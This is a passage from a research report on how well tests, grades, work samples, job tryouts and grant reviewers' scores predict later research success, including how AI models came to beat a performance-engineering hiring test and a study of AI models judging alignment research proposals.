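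Early experience of research may have been a better marker. McCabe and colleagues saw no clear differences in the students' educational histories, but the supplement to *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* shows two gaps. Of the students who had done an independent research project in high school, 31% became leaders, compared with 18% of those who had not. Of those who had joined an undergraduate research programme, 23% became leaders, compared with 10% of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as either of these less than once in 500 times, but the supplement makes dozens of comparisons, so both need confirming in another group.

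By contrast, students who had taken part in a mathematics or science contest or special programme before university became leaders slightly less often than the others (19% against 24%). The gap could be due to chance. It also isn't evidence about olympiad medals, because most people who enter school contests come nowhere near qualifying for an international team.

### Profiles that fit a field

McCabe and colleagues looked mostly at one trait at a time, whereas Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, tested combinations of abilities and values. Earlier researchers had derived two profiles, one scientific and one humanistic, from the combinations at age 13 that best predicted which degrees gifted children earned by 23. The scientific profile consists largely of being better at mathematics than at verbal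 reasoning and caring more about theoretical and economic matters, as *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains.

The three psychologists also applied these profiles, with the same weights as for the SMPY participants tested at 13, to 605 of the doctoral students of 1992. The profiles again distinguished people who had become eminent, in different ways, from their peers. This was a demanding check, because a formula fitted to one group often predicts worse in another, and the doctoral students had taken different tests at a different age.

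A funder could use such a profile to advise a gifted teenager deciding between physics and law. It is less useful for choosing among doctoral students in physics, most of whom already fit the scientific profile.

### What the GRE predicts

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001), the largest review of the GRE cited here, combined results for 82,659 graduate students. The first number in each cell of the table is the average correlation among enrolled students. The second is an estimate of the correlation among everyone who might apply, adjusted for range restriction. For grades and faculty ratings, the second number is also adjusted for measurement error in those outcomes.

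| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.24 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.45 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.50 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
| Amount of research produced | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.21 |
| Citations | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.24 |

The test predicts grades much better than it predicts research. Even after adjustment, the subject tests explain only about 6% of the variation in citations, and the quantitative test explains about 1% of the variation in the amount of research. In a bell-curve model, if a funder took the top tenth of applicants on a subject test, 19% of them would reach the top tenth for citations, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

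The research figures are also old. All the citation data and most of the data on the amount of research come from a 1966 report on applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. A correlation from that period may not hold for scientists who work in large teams and publish far more papers.

Later reviews have added little about research. *The validity of the graduate record examination* (2010) pooled nearly 100 studies and found that the test predicts grades and faculty ratings about equally well for master's and doctoral students. A more recent review, *A Meta-analysis on the predictive validity of graduate record examination*, discusses how coaching, motivation, family background and the way universities select students can affect the test's apparent value.

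Several studies of doctoral students have found that the test does not predict the outcomes that matter most. Hall et al. (2017) studied biomedical students who entered the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Test scores, grades, the amount of previous research experience and interview ratings were all unrelated to how much students published. Moneta-Koehler et al. (2017) found that scores at Vanderbilt University predicted first-semester grades moderately well, but not first-author papers, personal fellowships or completion of the doctorate. Their study covered 683 students, according to ASCB's *Can we anticipate graduate student success if we can't assess it?*

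### How admission can hide a test's value

These studies include only admitted students, and admissions committees rarely accept someone with a poor test score unless something else, such as a reference, is outstanding. Psychologists call this compensatory selection, and it can hide more of a test's value than range restriction alone. The same kind of selection bias can make early success look harmful among elite performers.

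Suppose that test scores and the strength of references are unrelated among applicants, and that each has a correlation of 0.4 with later research. If a university admits the top tenth on test scores alone, the test's correlation with research will fall to about 0.18 among its students. If it admits the top tenth on the sum of scores and references, the correlation will fall to about 0.10. In the second case, the test would explain 16% of the variation in research among applicants but only 1% among students, even though the university was right to use it.

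Alan Krueger and Stephen Wu found some direct evidence of this when they studied everyone who applied to one leading economics department, including those it rejected. GRE scores predicted the quality of the jobs the applicants later got, but among the students who enrolled there, the scores did not even predict grades.

Kuncel and colleagues thought it unlikely that compensatory selection had distorted their results, because the correlation between test scores and undergraduate grades varied little from study to study. That would rule out large differences between universities in how much they let a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, but not a distortion that was similar everywhere.

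Critics of the test accept part of this argument. Physics World's *US graduate entry exams not a predictor of PhD success, says study* reports that physicist Casey Miller's team analysed almost 4,000 physics doctoral students and concluded that the GRE does not reliably predict who will finish. Quantitative scores did predict completion in two of the team's four statistical models. When another physicist objected to the analysis, Miller and colleagues agreed that physics students' quantitative scores are nearly all close to perfect, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything.

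Critics also say that relying on the test keeps out people from under-represented groups. Compensatory selection should make references less predictive to the same degree as test scores, yet Hall et al. found that North Carolina students who published several first-author papers had arrived with clearly stronger references than those who published none, even though test scores were uninformative within the same group.

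The adjusted correlations are the better guide for a funder whose open call attracts people of very mixed ability, and ignoring test scores would then waste some information. If every applicant comes from a leading department, the lower figures apply and the scores are nearly useless. *GRE-Optional Policies in PhD Admissions* (2025) reports that universities have increasingly made the test optional, so fewer applicants may have scores at all.

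### Admissions rankings and first-year grades in economics

An admissions committee sees much more than a test score, so its judgement should predict better. *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (Athey, Katz and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 1,029 students who entered the top five American economics departments in the 1990s. Three of the departments supplied the rankings their committees had made before the students arrived.

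Students ranked 30 places higher in admissions earned first-year grades about 7 percentile points higher and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to finish the doctorate. But admissions rank did not predict the quality of a student's first job, even when it was the only predictor. Athey and colleagues say this calls into question awarding fellowships by admissions rank.

First-year grades predicted success better. Students who were 20 percentile points higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics had a 9.5 percentage point higher chance of a job at a top-20 economics department, a substantial gain given that only 20% of students got one. They also had a 12-point higher chance of finishing the doctorate. Part of the link with finishing is automatic, because students who fail their first-year courses have to leave. Among students who were in no danger of failing, the link was about half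 as large.

Even so, none of the models of job placement explained more than 12% of the variation in the rank of students' first jobs. Test scores and background accounted for 2%, and adding first-year grades raised this to 6%. Athey and colleagues concluded that there is no "easily recognizable star profile" for an economics student.

Students with first degrees from outside the United States earned much higher first-year grades than the others, but did not get much better jobs. Graduates of top American universities and liberal arts colleges got better jobs than their grades predicted. They may have had research skills that courses do not measure, or better connections. A first job reflects what hiring committees think of an economist who may have published almost nothing, so it is only an early sign of research quality.

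The rankings may be better than they look, since they could be tested only on students who had got into a top-five department, after the committees had rejected most of the weaker applicants. But first-year grades predicted jobs even among these students. It is unclear why. The courses may teach skills that research requires, good grades may attract influential professors' attention, or ability and diligence may help with both courses and research.

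### Funding people who can start soon

A funder who needs results within a few years has good reasons to look at doctoral students. They have already chosen research and begun to do it, whereas many of the ablest children in SMPY never became researchers. The funder also has to forecast the next few years of work rather than a whole career. Some students will still leave, and about a quarter of the economics students had not finished their doctorates by 2006.

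The economics study shows that even a shorter forecast can be inaccurate. The main advantage of this stage is that candidates have done some research that a funder can examine. The North Carolina results suggest that the amount of research experience matters less than how well the candidate did, as judged by a scientist who saw the work. I would therefore give more weight to a detailed reference from a research supervisor, and to the work itself, than to a GRE score or months spent in a laboratory. However, the evidence for references comes from one programme and compares students who published several papers with students who published none, so it may exaggerate how well references distinguish between more similar candidates.

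The economics departments learned more about their students' prospects from one year of coursework than from the whole admissions process. A funder can use that information by paying for the first year and then deciding on the rest, instead of committing five years of money at admission.

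## Work samples in ordinary hiring

A *work sample* is a short test in which a job candidate does part of the job, such as wiring a panel for an electrician or speeding up a slow program for a programmer. Psychologists have spent most of a century comparing work samples with interviews, reasoning tests and other hiring methods. Nearly all of their research concerns ordinary jobs, but it gives a funder some idea of how well a few hours of someone's work predict their performance over the following years.

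### How researchers check a hiring method

Researchers find a hiring method's validity coefficient by using the method to score a group of people, then correlating the scores with a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating.

In a *predictive* study, researchers test applicants, wait until those hired have worked for a while, and then collect the ratings. This resembles real hiring, but it is slow and yields no ratings for rejected applicants. In a *concurrent* study, researchers test current employees and collect ratings at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker and far more common. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier reviews in which 74% to 98% of the studies were concurrent. The 98% is for work samples, where 53 of 54 studies tested current staff.

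Almost all the evidence on work samples comes from current staff, and it may not hold for applicants. Staff have practised the job, and they may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. The employer may also have dismissed some of the worst and promoted some of the best.

### Schmidt and Hunter's ranking

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter ranked 19 hiring methods by how well they predict job performance. Their article became the standard reference, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had been cited more than 6,500 times. Work samples came first, with a validity of 0.54. Tests of general mental ability, which resemble IQ tests, tied for second with structured interviews at 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer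 scores the answers on a set scale. Unstructured interviews had a validity of 0.38, and years of experience 0.18.

Schmidt and Hunter still treated ability tests as the central method and judged the others by how much they added to an ability test's predictions. An ability test is cheap and works for people with no training in the job, whereas a work sample requires candidates who can already do some of the work.

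All of these figures are adjusted correlations. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes the two most common adjustments. One corrects for error in the ratings. The other corrects for range restriction, which occurs because the people hired have a narrower range of scores than the applicants did.

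### One raw correlation, two estimates

The 0.51 figure for ability tests comes from studies that the US Employment Service ran with its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). In jobs of medium complexity, the raw correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings averaged 0.28.

Ratings contain a lot of error. Hunter assumed that if two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at about 0.60. To estimate how well the test would predict error-free ratings, one divides the raw correlation by the square root of that number:

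0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36.

The next step depends on how much more widely scores spread among applicants than among the workers tested. Call the ratio of the two standard deviations *U*, and the correlation so far *r*. The usual formula is

corrected correlation = (*r* × *U*) / √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1)).

Hunter put *U* at 1.5, which gives

(0.36 × 1.5) / √(1 + 0.36² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.50.

This is the published 0.51, apart from rounding. If applicants' scores spread no more widely than workers' scores, *U* is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.36. Ability explains about a quarter of the differences in performance under the first estimate and about an eighth under the second. The two estimates use the same data and differ only because of an assumption about applicants whom the researchers never tested.

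Hunter had no scores from applicants for each job, so he pooled workers from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. Sackett and colleagues consider the result implausible because the employers in these studies had not used GATB scores to hire. To narrow the spread as much as Hunter's figure implies, the employers would have had to both hire on something that correlated at 0.8 or more with the test and reject most applicants.

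### The flaw and the revised figures

Other reviews took *U* from predictive studies, the only ones with scores from applicants, and wrongly applied it to every study. In some predictive studies the employer hired people on the test itself, which narrows the range of scores a great deal. If an employer hires the top half on a test, the standard deviation among those hired is only 60% of the applicants'. If the employer instead hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores falls only to about 90% of the applicants'. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of different hiring methods with a correlation much above 0.5, so they expect range restriction to be small in most studies of current staff.

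For example, a European review of ability tests had estimates of *U* for 20 of its 120 studies, with an average of 1.61. It applied that average to all the studies, although 78% had tested current staff. This correction and the adjustment for error in the ratings together raised the correlation from a raw 0.29 to 0.62.

Sackett and colleagues kept only the corrections for which they found a sound basis. The last column of the table shows the range of validity across settings, excluding the lowest and highest tenth.

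| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Questionnaire about past experience, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
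| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The estimate for work samples fell because it now rests on a newer review, not because of range restriction. The 1998 figure came from a 1974 article written before psychologists had modern methods for combining studies. A 2005 review found a raw correlation of 0.26, which rises to 0.33 after correcting for error in the measures of performance.

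In a bell-curve model, if an employer hires the top tenth of candidates on a work sample with a validity of 0.54, about 35% of those hired will be in the top tenth of all candidates for performance. The figure is 23% if the work sample's validity is 0.33, 28% for a structured interview with the average validity of 0.42, and 10% if the employer hires at random.

Results vary a lot around that average because "structured interview" covers many different procedures, and questions written in advance can still be poor ones. A funder who wants results near the top of the range must work out what the job requires and train interviewers to score answers consistently. The four methods with the highest revised averages all use material specific to the job, which Sackett and colleagues take as support for sampling what people will do at work instead of measuring general traits.

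Employers can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the best weighted combination of six common measures, including an ability test and a structured interview, would have a validity of 0.61. About 40% of the candidates who scored in the top tenth would then perform in the top tenth. Without the ability test, the validity would fall only to 0.56, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates.

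### The dispute over ability tests

Several psychologists defend the older estimates. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that restriction among current staff is often severe. They think the overall judgement an employer uses to hire could well correlate at 0.9 with the test under study, and that it is not unusual to hire 30% of applicants or fewer. They also object to the formula Sackett and colleagues used to estimate the effect of restriction.

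Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, suggests why the correlation might be so high. Employers want people who can reason and learn, and they infer those qualities from interviews and education even without a formal test. People also choose jobs that suit their ability.

A correlation of 0.9 still seems too high for most employers. Interviews and work samples correlate with ability tests at about 0.3 to 0.4. Four methods that each correlated at 0.4 with the test and at 0.3 with one another would together correlate with the test at only about 0.58. Self-sorting does not justify much correction either, because people sort themselves before they apply, and only what happens after they apply can make the workers' range narrower than the applicants'.

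Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues assumed the amount of range restriction when they could have measured it. The GATB manual gives the spread of scores for each group of workers, and Hunter used those numbers. Ones and Viswesvaran also argue that a low estimate is not safe, because it is biased too and could lead employers to choose methods with less evidence behind them.

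In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered with raw data from a later set of GATB studies, which covered about 38,000 people, as many as the older set. They repeated Hunter's method and reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because earlier research had found that applicants for a single job vary about that much less than the whole workforce. The estimated spread was only 6% wider among applicants than among workers.

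They also cited Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, who went back to hundreds of the original GATB reports and found less restriction than Hunter had. With the same 10% reduction, their figures imply that applicants' scores spread about 16% more widely. Applying each assumption to the raw correlation of 0.28 gives these estimates:

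| Source of the assumption | Applicants' spread compared with workers' | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | the same | 0.36 |
| Later GATB studies | 6% wider | 0.38 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's figures, reduced by 10% | 16% wider | 0.41 |
| Hunter's estimate | 50% wider | 0.50 |

The measurements suggest that leaving out the correction for range restriction makes the estimate a little too low, and that Hunter's correction made it much too high. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues accept that some settings produce heavy restriction but consider them uncommon.

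Newer data suggest an even lower average. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* (2024), a review Sackett co-wrote, combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The raw correlation between ability and job performance was 0.16, and the corrected one was 0.22. Critics would dispute the correction, but the raw correlation is also well below the 0.28 in Hunter's data.

Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen an early version of this review, suspected that recent studies were unrepresentative because researchers promoting a new test like to show that it improves on the predictions of an ability test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this and found no difference between studies that reported such a benefit and the others. They think supervisors now give more weight to teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on ability. Ones and Viswesvaran are unconvinced because jobs have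 also become more complex.

*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) also finds that researchers overcorrect when they compare workers with national norms instead of recent local applicants. Several of the critics have since continued the argument together in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

The dispute over correcting for range restriction matters less for work samples. The revised figure of 0.33 comes from a 2005 review led by Roth, one of the three critics in the 2023 exchange, and that review did not correct for range restriction. Schmidt used the same figure in an unpublished update of the 1998 ranking. Correcting for the heaviest restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible among current staff would raise the validity of any method by at most 0.04.

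### Ratings of ordinary work

All these figures measure how well a method predicts a supervisor's rating of someone's overall performance. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that ability tests may be better at predicting other outcomes, such as success in training.

Performance ratings also measure different things in different studies. Sackett and colleagues describe a comparison of ability tests with assessment centres, where observers score candidates on simulated tasks. In separate reviews, ability tests predicted ratings better than assessment centres did (0.51 against 0.37). In studies where the same people had taken both and received the same ratings, assessment centres predicted better (0.44 against 0.22). The ability-test studies in the separate reviews had mostly rated how well people did their tasks, while the assessment-centre studies had used a broader idea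 of performance. Small differences in the ranking of methods therefore mean little.

The larger problem for research is that a rating summarises ordinary work over a period, while a scientific reputation may depend on one or two results. A scientist who spends three years on a hard problem and then solves it might receive poor ratings for most of that time. Supervisors also agree less about workers in complex jobs, where their ratings of the same worker correlate at about 0.48, compared with 0.60 in simple jobs.

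The studies also don't count rare successes, so they give neither a hit rate nor coverage for exceptional work. If a work sample predicted the quality of a research career as well as it predicts ratings, which is a generous assumption, a person at the cutoff for the top 1 in 1,000 on the test would have a 1.4% chance of reaching the top 1 in 1,000 in research, by the formula in the first section. At the validity reported in 1998, the chance would be 4.6%.

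### Research and engineering jobs

The large reviews average over many kinds of work and give no separate figures for scientists or engineers. The older GATB studies come closest, because Hunter sorted the jobs by complexity. In the figures Ones and Viswesvaran reproduce, the raw correlation between ability and performance rose from 0.13 in unskilled jobs to 0.21 in semi-skilled jobs, 0.26 in technical and skilled jobs, and 0.32 in professional and managerial jobs.

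The pattern holds without any correction for range restriction. Correcting only for error in the ratings gives a figure of 0.41 for professional and managerial jobs. (Ones and Viswesvaran prefer 0.58 or 0.74, depending on the formula for range restriction.) The revised average of 0.31 is therefore probably too low for jobs that resemble research, when applicants vary widely in ability. But the 0.41 figure is based on only 36 studies, which are more than 40 years old. Among students at leading science departments, who vary much less in ability, test scores predicted little about later research.

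A work sample is more useful for people who have started doing research. A funder could ask a doctoral student to criticise a paper, design an experiment or find the error in a proof. A 20-year-old who has never done research might fail such a task through inexperience, so a structured interview about hypothetical problems or an ability test would be fairer. A short task also leaves out much of the job. A candidate can show in four hours whether they can analyse data, but probably not whether they choose good questions or know when to abandon a bad one.

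### Tryouts

In a job tryout, which this report calls a work trial, the candidate does the real job for days or months before the employer makes a final decision. Some alignment organisations hire this way, as a later section describes.

Schmidt and Hunter gave tryouts a validity of 0.44, higher than that of any method in the revised table. But the figure goes back to a 1972 technical report on hiring in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues could find only the average, not how long the tryouts lasted, how many people took part or what the researchers corrected for, and they left tryouts out of their comparison. The most widely cited figure on work trials is therefore almost useless as evidence about research.

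There are still good reasons to expect a tryout to predict performance better than a short test. Psychologists distinguish *maximum* performance, what people achieve when they try their hardest for a short time, from *typical* performance, what they do from day to day. A large US Army study tested maximum performance by having soldiers carry out tasks such as repairing a radio while an observer ticked off each step. Most people can concentrate for an afternoon with someone watching, so a test like that cannot measure whether they will keep working when a project goes badly, but a tryout of several months might.

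A long tryout also gives good and bad luck more time to even out. But the person who supervises it often writes the later ratings too, and may be reluctant to admit having chosen badly. This would make tryouts look more accurate than they are. Tryouts also cost far more than tests, and people with secure jobs may refuse them, so a funder who requires one could lose some of the best candidates.

### When an AI model can do the test

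The studies behind these figures measured what people could do without modern AI. Today a candidate can have an AI model do a take-home task, so the result may reflect the model's ability more than the candidate's.

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), by Tristan Hume of the AI company Anthropic, explains how successive versions of Claude, the company's AI model, defeated a hiring test for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialised chips. Hume designed the test in late 2023. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI. The task was too long for even the strongest candidates to finish, so the test could distinguish between them, much as the SAT did when the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave it to 12-year-olds.

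About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Hume reports that the person with by far the best score in the first group soon found a way around a fault that was holding up a product launch, and that several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. These examples are not a validity study, because Anthropic has no record of how the people it rejected would have done.

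By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better if they had given the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume wrote a second version that started from the points where Opus 4 struggled, and he cut the time limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 passed that version in under an hour and matched the best human score within two hours.

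Suppose a work sample has a validity of 0.33 and candidates submit an AI's answer whenever it is better than their own. Everyone who would have done worse than the AI then gets the same score.

| Share of candidates whom the AI beats | Validity of the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.07 |

The few candidates who beat the AI still rank at the top, so an employer who wants only the very best loses little at first. At Anthropic, for example, the first version of the test could still identify the strongest applicants after Opus 4 outperformed most of the others. It became useless for that purpose only when a model matched the best applicants. The calculation leaves out candidates who, working with the AI, do better than either would alone. That skill may be valuable in the job, but employers know little about how well it predicts performance.

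Some of Hume's colleagues proposed banning AI from the test. Hume rejected this because a ban is hard to enforce and because engineers use AI on the job. Elsewhere, Anthropic does ask candidates to complete take-home tests without AI unless told otherwise. Another proposal was to require candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But people need about half of the two hours to understand the problem, and by then Claude would be so far ahead that they might do best to let it work and watch.

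Hume first tried a harder problem taken from real work, and Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. The third version consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language that Claude had seen few examples of. People could beat Opus 4.5 at these, but the puzzles look much less like the job. Hume writes that realistic tests may no longer be an option.

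The puzzles in the new version are less like the job, which is a drawback if tests work best when they resemble it. Early scores agree well with the quality of candidates' past work, but Hume does not yet report how the people hired with the new version have performed. More capable models have appeared since January 2026, so the puzzles may no longer work.

The work of Anthropic's performance engineers has also shifted toward difficult debugging, designing systems, and checking and simplifying code that Claude has written. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. In early 2026, human experts with unlimited time could still beat Claude on the original task. Employers who want to see what a candidate adds to an AI model may therefore need longer trials, which cost more and have much less research behind them than short tests.

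## How well expert reviewers pick research that succeeds

After a long work trial, someone must judge whether the candidate's research was any good. Research funders rely on this kind of judgement when they ask scientists in the field to rate applications, then fund the highest-rated projects. Funders keep the scores, and papers list the grants that supported them, so economists can check whether the higher-rated projects turned out better.

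### Scores and later citations

About 200 committees of scientists review applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Up to three members give each application a first score, and the committee rejects the weakest 40% to 50% without discussion. Every member scores the rest after the committee discusses them, and the NIH turns each application's average score into a percentile rank. A rank of 5 puts an application in the best 5% that its committee saw that year. The NIH then funds applications from the best rank downward until the money runs out.

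In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers each project produced within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. The table shows how much lower output was for projects that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 points).

| What the comparison allows for | Papers | Citations |
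|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −15% | −19% |
| Committee and year | −9% | −20% |
| Also the applicant's past papers and citations | −7% | −15% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, university, gender and ethnicity | −7% | −15% |

Reviewers apparently learn something from an application that they could not get from a CV, rather than just giving good scores to well-known scientists who then write good papers. In the last two rows, allowing for past publications reduced the gap in citations from 20% to 15%, and allowing for experience, earlier grants and university as well made almost no further difference.

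Worse scores also went with 14% fewer patents, and the gap was widest for the most cited papers. A project with a score one standard deviation worse produced 16% fewer papers among the most cited 5% of their year, and 22% fewer among the most cited 0.1%. Most of this advantage came from the very best scores. Projects scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than projects scored near 10, a difference equal to the average number per project. There was almost no difference between projects scored 20 and 30. Good scores did not help the NIH avoid weak papers, since better-scored projects also produced slightly more papers in the less-cited half.

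### The same grants, a gloomier conclusion

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that Li and Agha had included many projects that would have no chance of funding today because their scores were worse than 40. The NIH now rarely funds anything scored worse than 20, and some of its institutes stop at around 10. Fang and colleagues therefore kept only the 102,740 projects with scores of 20 or better.

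Within that range, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one project from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited project had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 projects with a perfect score of 0, 17% received no citations at all. Fang and colleagues also estimated that if the NIH could fund only half of these projects and chose them by score, a project from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. That estimate looks too high, because the 54% figure implies a chance of about 53%.

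The two studies found effects of nearly the same size. In Li and Agha's data, the average project received 291 citations, but the standard deviation was 574 because a few projects received thousands. A 19% fall is about 54 citations, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which means the correlation between scores and citations is about 0.09, the same as in the reanalysis.

A correlation that small matters across the NIH's projects but is little help in comparing two applications. If the NIH could improve the scores of 1,000 average projects by one standard deviation, and the link between scores and citations held, it would gain about 50,000 citations. But in a bell-curve model with the same correlation, only 13% of the projects in the top tenth for scores would reach the top tenth for citations, compared with 10% if the NIH picked at random.

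Fang and colleagues accept that projects with scores of 2 or better received clearly more citations than the rest, but they go too far in concluding that reviewers cannot tell projects apart between 3 and 20. They based this partly on comparisons between neighbouring scores, such as 8 and 9. By their own estimate, a one-point difference in score corresponds to about 10 citations. With about 5,000 projects at each score and such variable citation counts, the standard error of a comparison between neighbours is about 12 citations, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 10.

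They suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among those by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grants. A lottery would save reviewers the work of ranking strong applications but lose a small amount of information. The loss would be greatest for the few applications with outstanding scores, which a funder looking for exceptional research most wants to fund.

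### What the rejected applications would have shown

Both studies cover only funded projects. Li and Agha had good reason to leave out rejected ones. A grant pays for equipment and staff, so comparing funded with rejected projects would mix up the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money.

Looking only at funded projects makes reviewers seem worse at judging the whole pool of applications than they are. Scores across all applications run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29, but the standard deviation among funded projects was only about 10. If we apply the correction for range restriction that psychologists use on hiring tests, the correlation of 0.09 rises to about 0.25. That is probably too high, because the correction assumes that a given difference in scores predicts the same difference in success at every level, and Li and Agha found that scores mattered most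 at the top.

Funding projects out of score order has a similar effect. About 1% of the funded projects scored worse than 50, and these did better than their scores suggested, presumably because NIH staff had seen promise in them. The data don't include the weakly scored projects that went unfunded.

Other problems could make reviewers look better than they are. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for grants grew, so newer projects tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing projects within the same year, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust for it. They also note that the NIH often cuts the budgets of projects it funds out of order, which may reduce what those projects produce.

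Neither study can measure coverage, the share of the best research that reviewers would have picked. By 2013 the NIH was funding only 14% of applications, and nobody knows how many of the other 86% would have led to important discoveries. Most of the applicants were established scientists proposing a particular project, whereas a funder choosing a 22-year-old has less evidence and has to forecast over a longer period.

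### Two reviewers, one application

If two reviewers give the same application very different scores, at least one score measures its quality poorly. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) re-created the NIH's review process and had several reviewers score each application. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer assigned than on the research proposed.

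Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still agreed no more than by chance. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two members of the team (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reports agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

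All the applications in that experiment had eventually won funding, so they were probably similar in quality and harder for reviewers to agree on. But a later experiment also found low agreement among 412 scientists who scored 48 NIH applications, half of them unfunded.

The largest body of evidence comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the choice of reviewer or chance. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised this to 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

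Differences in reviewers' harshness explain little of their disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting scores for harshness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depends on how a particular reviewer judges a particular application. Specialists in an application's topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice more problems that are open to argument, or may receive the hardest applications. Either way, Colbourn's proposed panel of top alignment researchers might well disagree about whom to invite.

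Reviewers seem to agree more easily on which applications to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. The scoring scale partly explains this gap. Fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and all others from 2.0 to 5.0, so every strong application was close to the cutoff and a small difference of opinion could move it across. A funder with few places faces the same difficulty, because most of its hard decisions are about applications near the cutoff.

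### Judging alignment proposals

In medicine, reviewers' scores can eventually be compared with an external measure, even if only citation counts. Much alignment research concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, so its results are harder to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had no record of which proposals had succeeded, so they compared the models' judgments with those of experienced researchers.

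The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship run by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 such questions. The topics included keeping untrustworthy models harmless and supervising models more capable than people.

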